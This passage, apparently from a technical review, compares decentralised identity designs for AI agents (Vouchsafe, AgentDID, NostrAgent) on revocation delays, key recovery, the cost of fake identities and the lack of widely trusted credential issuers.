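An attacker can exploit this by blocking or delaying revocations and burns. Kuri points out that withholding a statement can only prolong existing permissions, not create new ones. But if the withheld statement burns a stolen key, the thief can keep using that key to grant new permissions at any service that hasn't received the burn.

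An expiry time limits the delay, but Vouchsafe's core rules don't include one because an offline computer may not have a reliable clock. The command-line tool makes statements expire after 24 hours by default. With that setting, the warehouse computer would stop accepting the vouch at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, if it checks expiry and its clock is right. Expiry doesn't help against a stolen key, because the thief can choose the expiry time of any statement they sign with it.

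### Compared with a central issuer

| | Central issuer | AgentDID | Vouchsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery by the operator | Can sign a token for any agent | No operator can sign for every agent, but a trusted issuer can certify false claims | No operator, but a trusted identity can vouch for anything within its permitted purposes |
| Recovery after key loss | An administrator can register a new key under the old name | The administrative key can replace a lost operational key | None: the owner needs a new identity |
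| Speed of revocation | Immediate if services ask the issuer each time, otherwise when the token expires | A key change takes effect after the blockchain records it and verifiers refresh their copies | When the service receives the revocation, which may be never |
| Proof that two agents are distinct | Only if the issuer checks who is registering | Shows separate identifiers, not separate owners | None: anyone can create identities for free |

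AgentDID recovers from key loss better than Vouchsafe because a DID stays the same when its keys change. But only the administrative key can change the DID document, so an owner who loses that key can no longer replace either key.

*NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) reduces this risk by having the owner commit to the next key in advance. The agent's record contains a hash of that key, so a thief with only the current key can't replace it with one of their own. By default, the old key still works for an hour after it is replaced. An owner who loses both keys can't recover.

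Xu and colleagues measured how long it took to register an agent but not to revoke one. Their prototype keeps DID documents in memory, so a verifier might accept a stolen key after the supplier had removed it. Credentials are harder to withdraw than keys because the listed checks cover expiry but not revocation. In an example by Ramil and colleagues, a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final on a blockchain, or four minutes at 12 seconds per block. They propose holding large trades for 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, so that a revocation can take effect first.

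None of these designs can prove that two agents have different owners. Ramil and colleagues prove that an attacker can't impersonate a registered agent, but they rely on the cost of registering to deter mass registration. At AgentDID's estimated price, a million registrations would cost about $880,000, whereas on Moltbook they cost nothing. A few fakes are still cheap even when each identity carries a charge, as in Larsen and Moghaddam's design. They calculate that five fakes endorsing one another could reach a trust score of 0.48 out of 1 for 0.00005 bitcoin, which is $5 if a bitcoin costs $100,000.

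### Evidence from proofs, prototypes and use

If its assumptions hold, AgentDID's theorem supports its resistance to forged signatures and credentials. Kuri offers no comparable theorem for Vouchsafe as a whole, but some properties follow from its construction. For example, two services with the same statements and settings must reach the same decision. Vouchsafe has working software for browsers and servers, but Kuri reports no measurements of its speed or of how quickly revocations spread.

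The NostrAgent prototype publishes signed statements through relays, which are servers that store and forward them. In a local test with five agents and three relays, a revocation took a median of 337 milliseconds to reach all the relays. This doesn't show how revocation would work among thousands of companies. The relays also don't synchronise, so someone with a stolen key could publish conflicting statements to different relays without being detected.

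Wide use would also require issuers that strangers trust. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the standards for decentralised identity are mature but that no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials exists. The closest model is Let's Encrypt, which made encrypted websites common by issuing free certificates automatically. No organisation has both the standing and the funding to do the same for agents. If a few issuers became that widely trusted, anyone who stole one of their signing keys could certify false agents to everyone who relied on that issuer.
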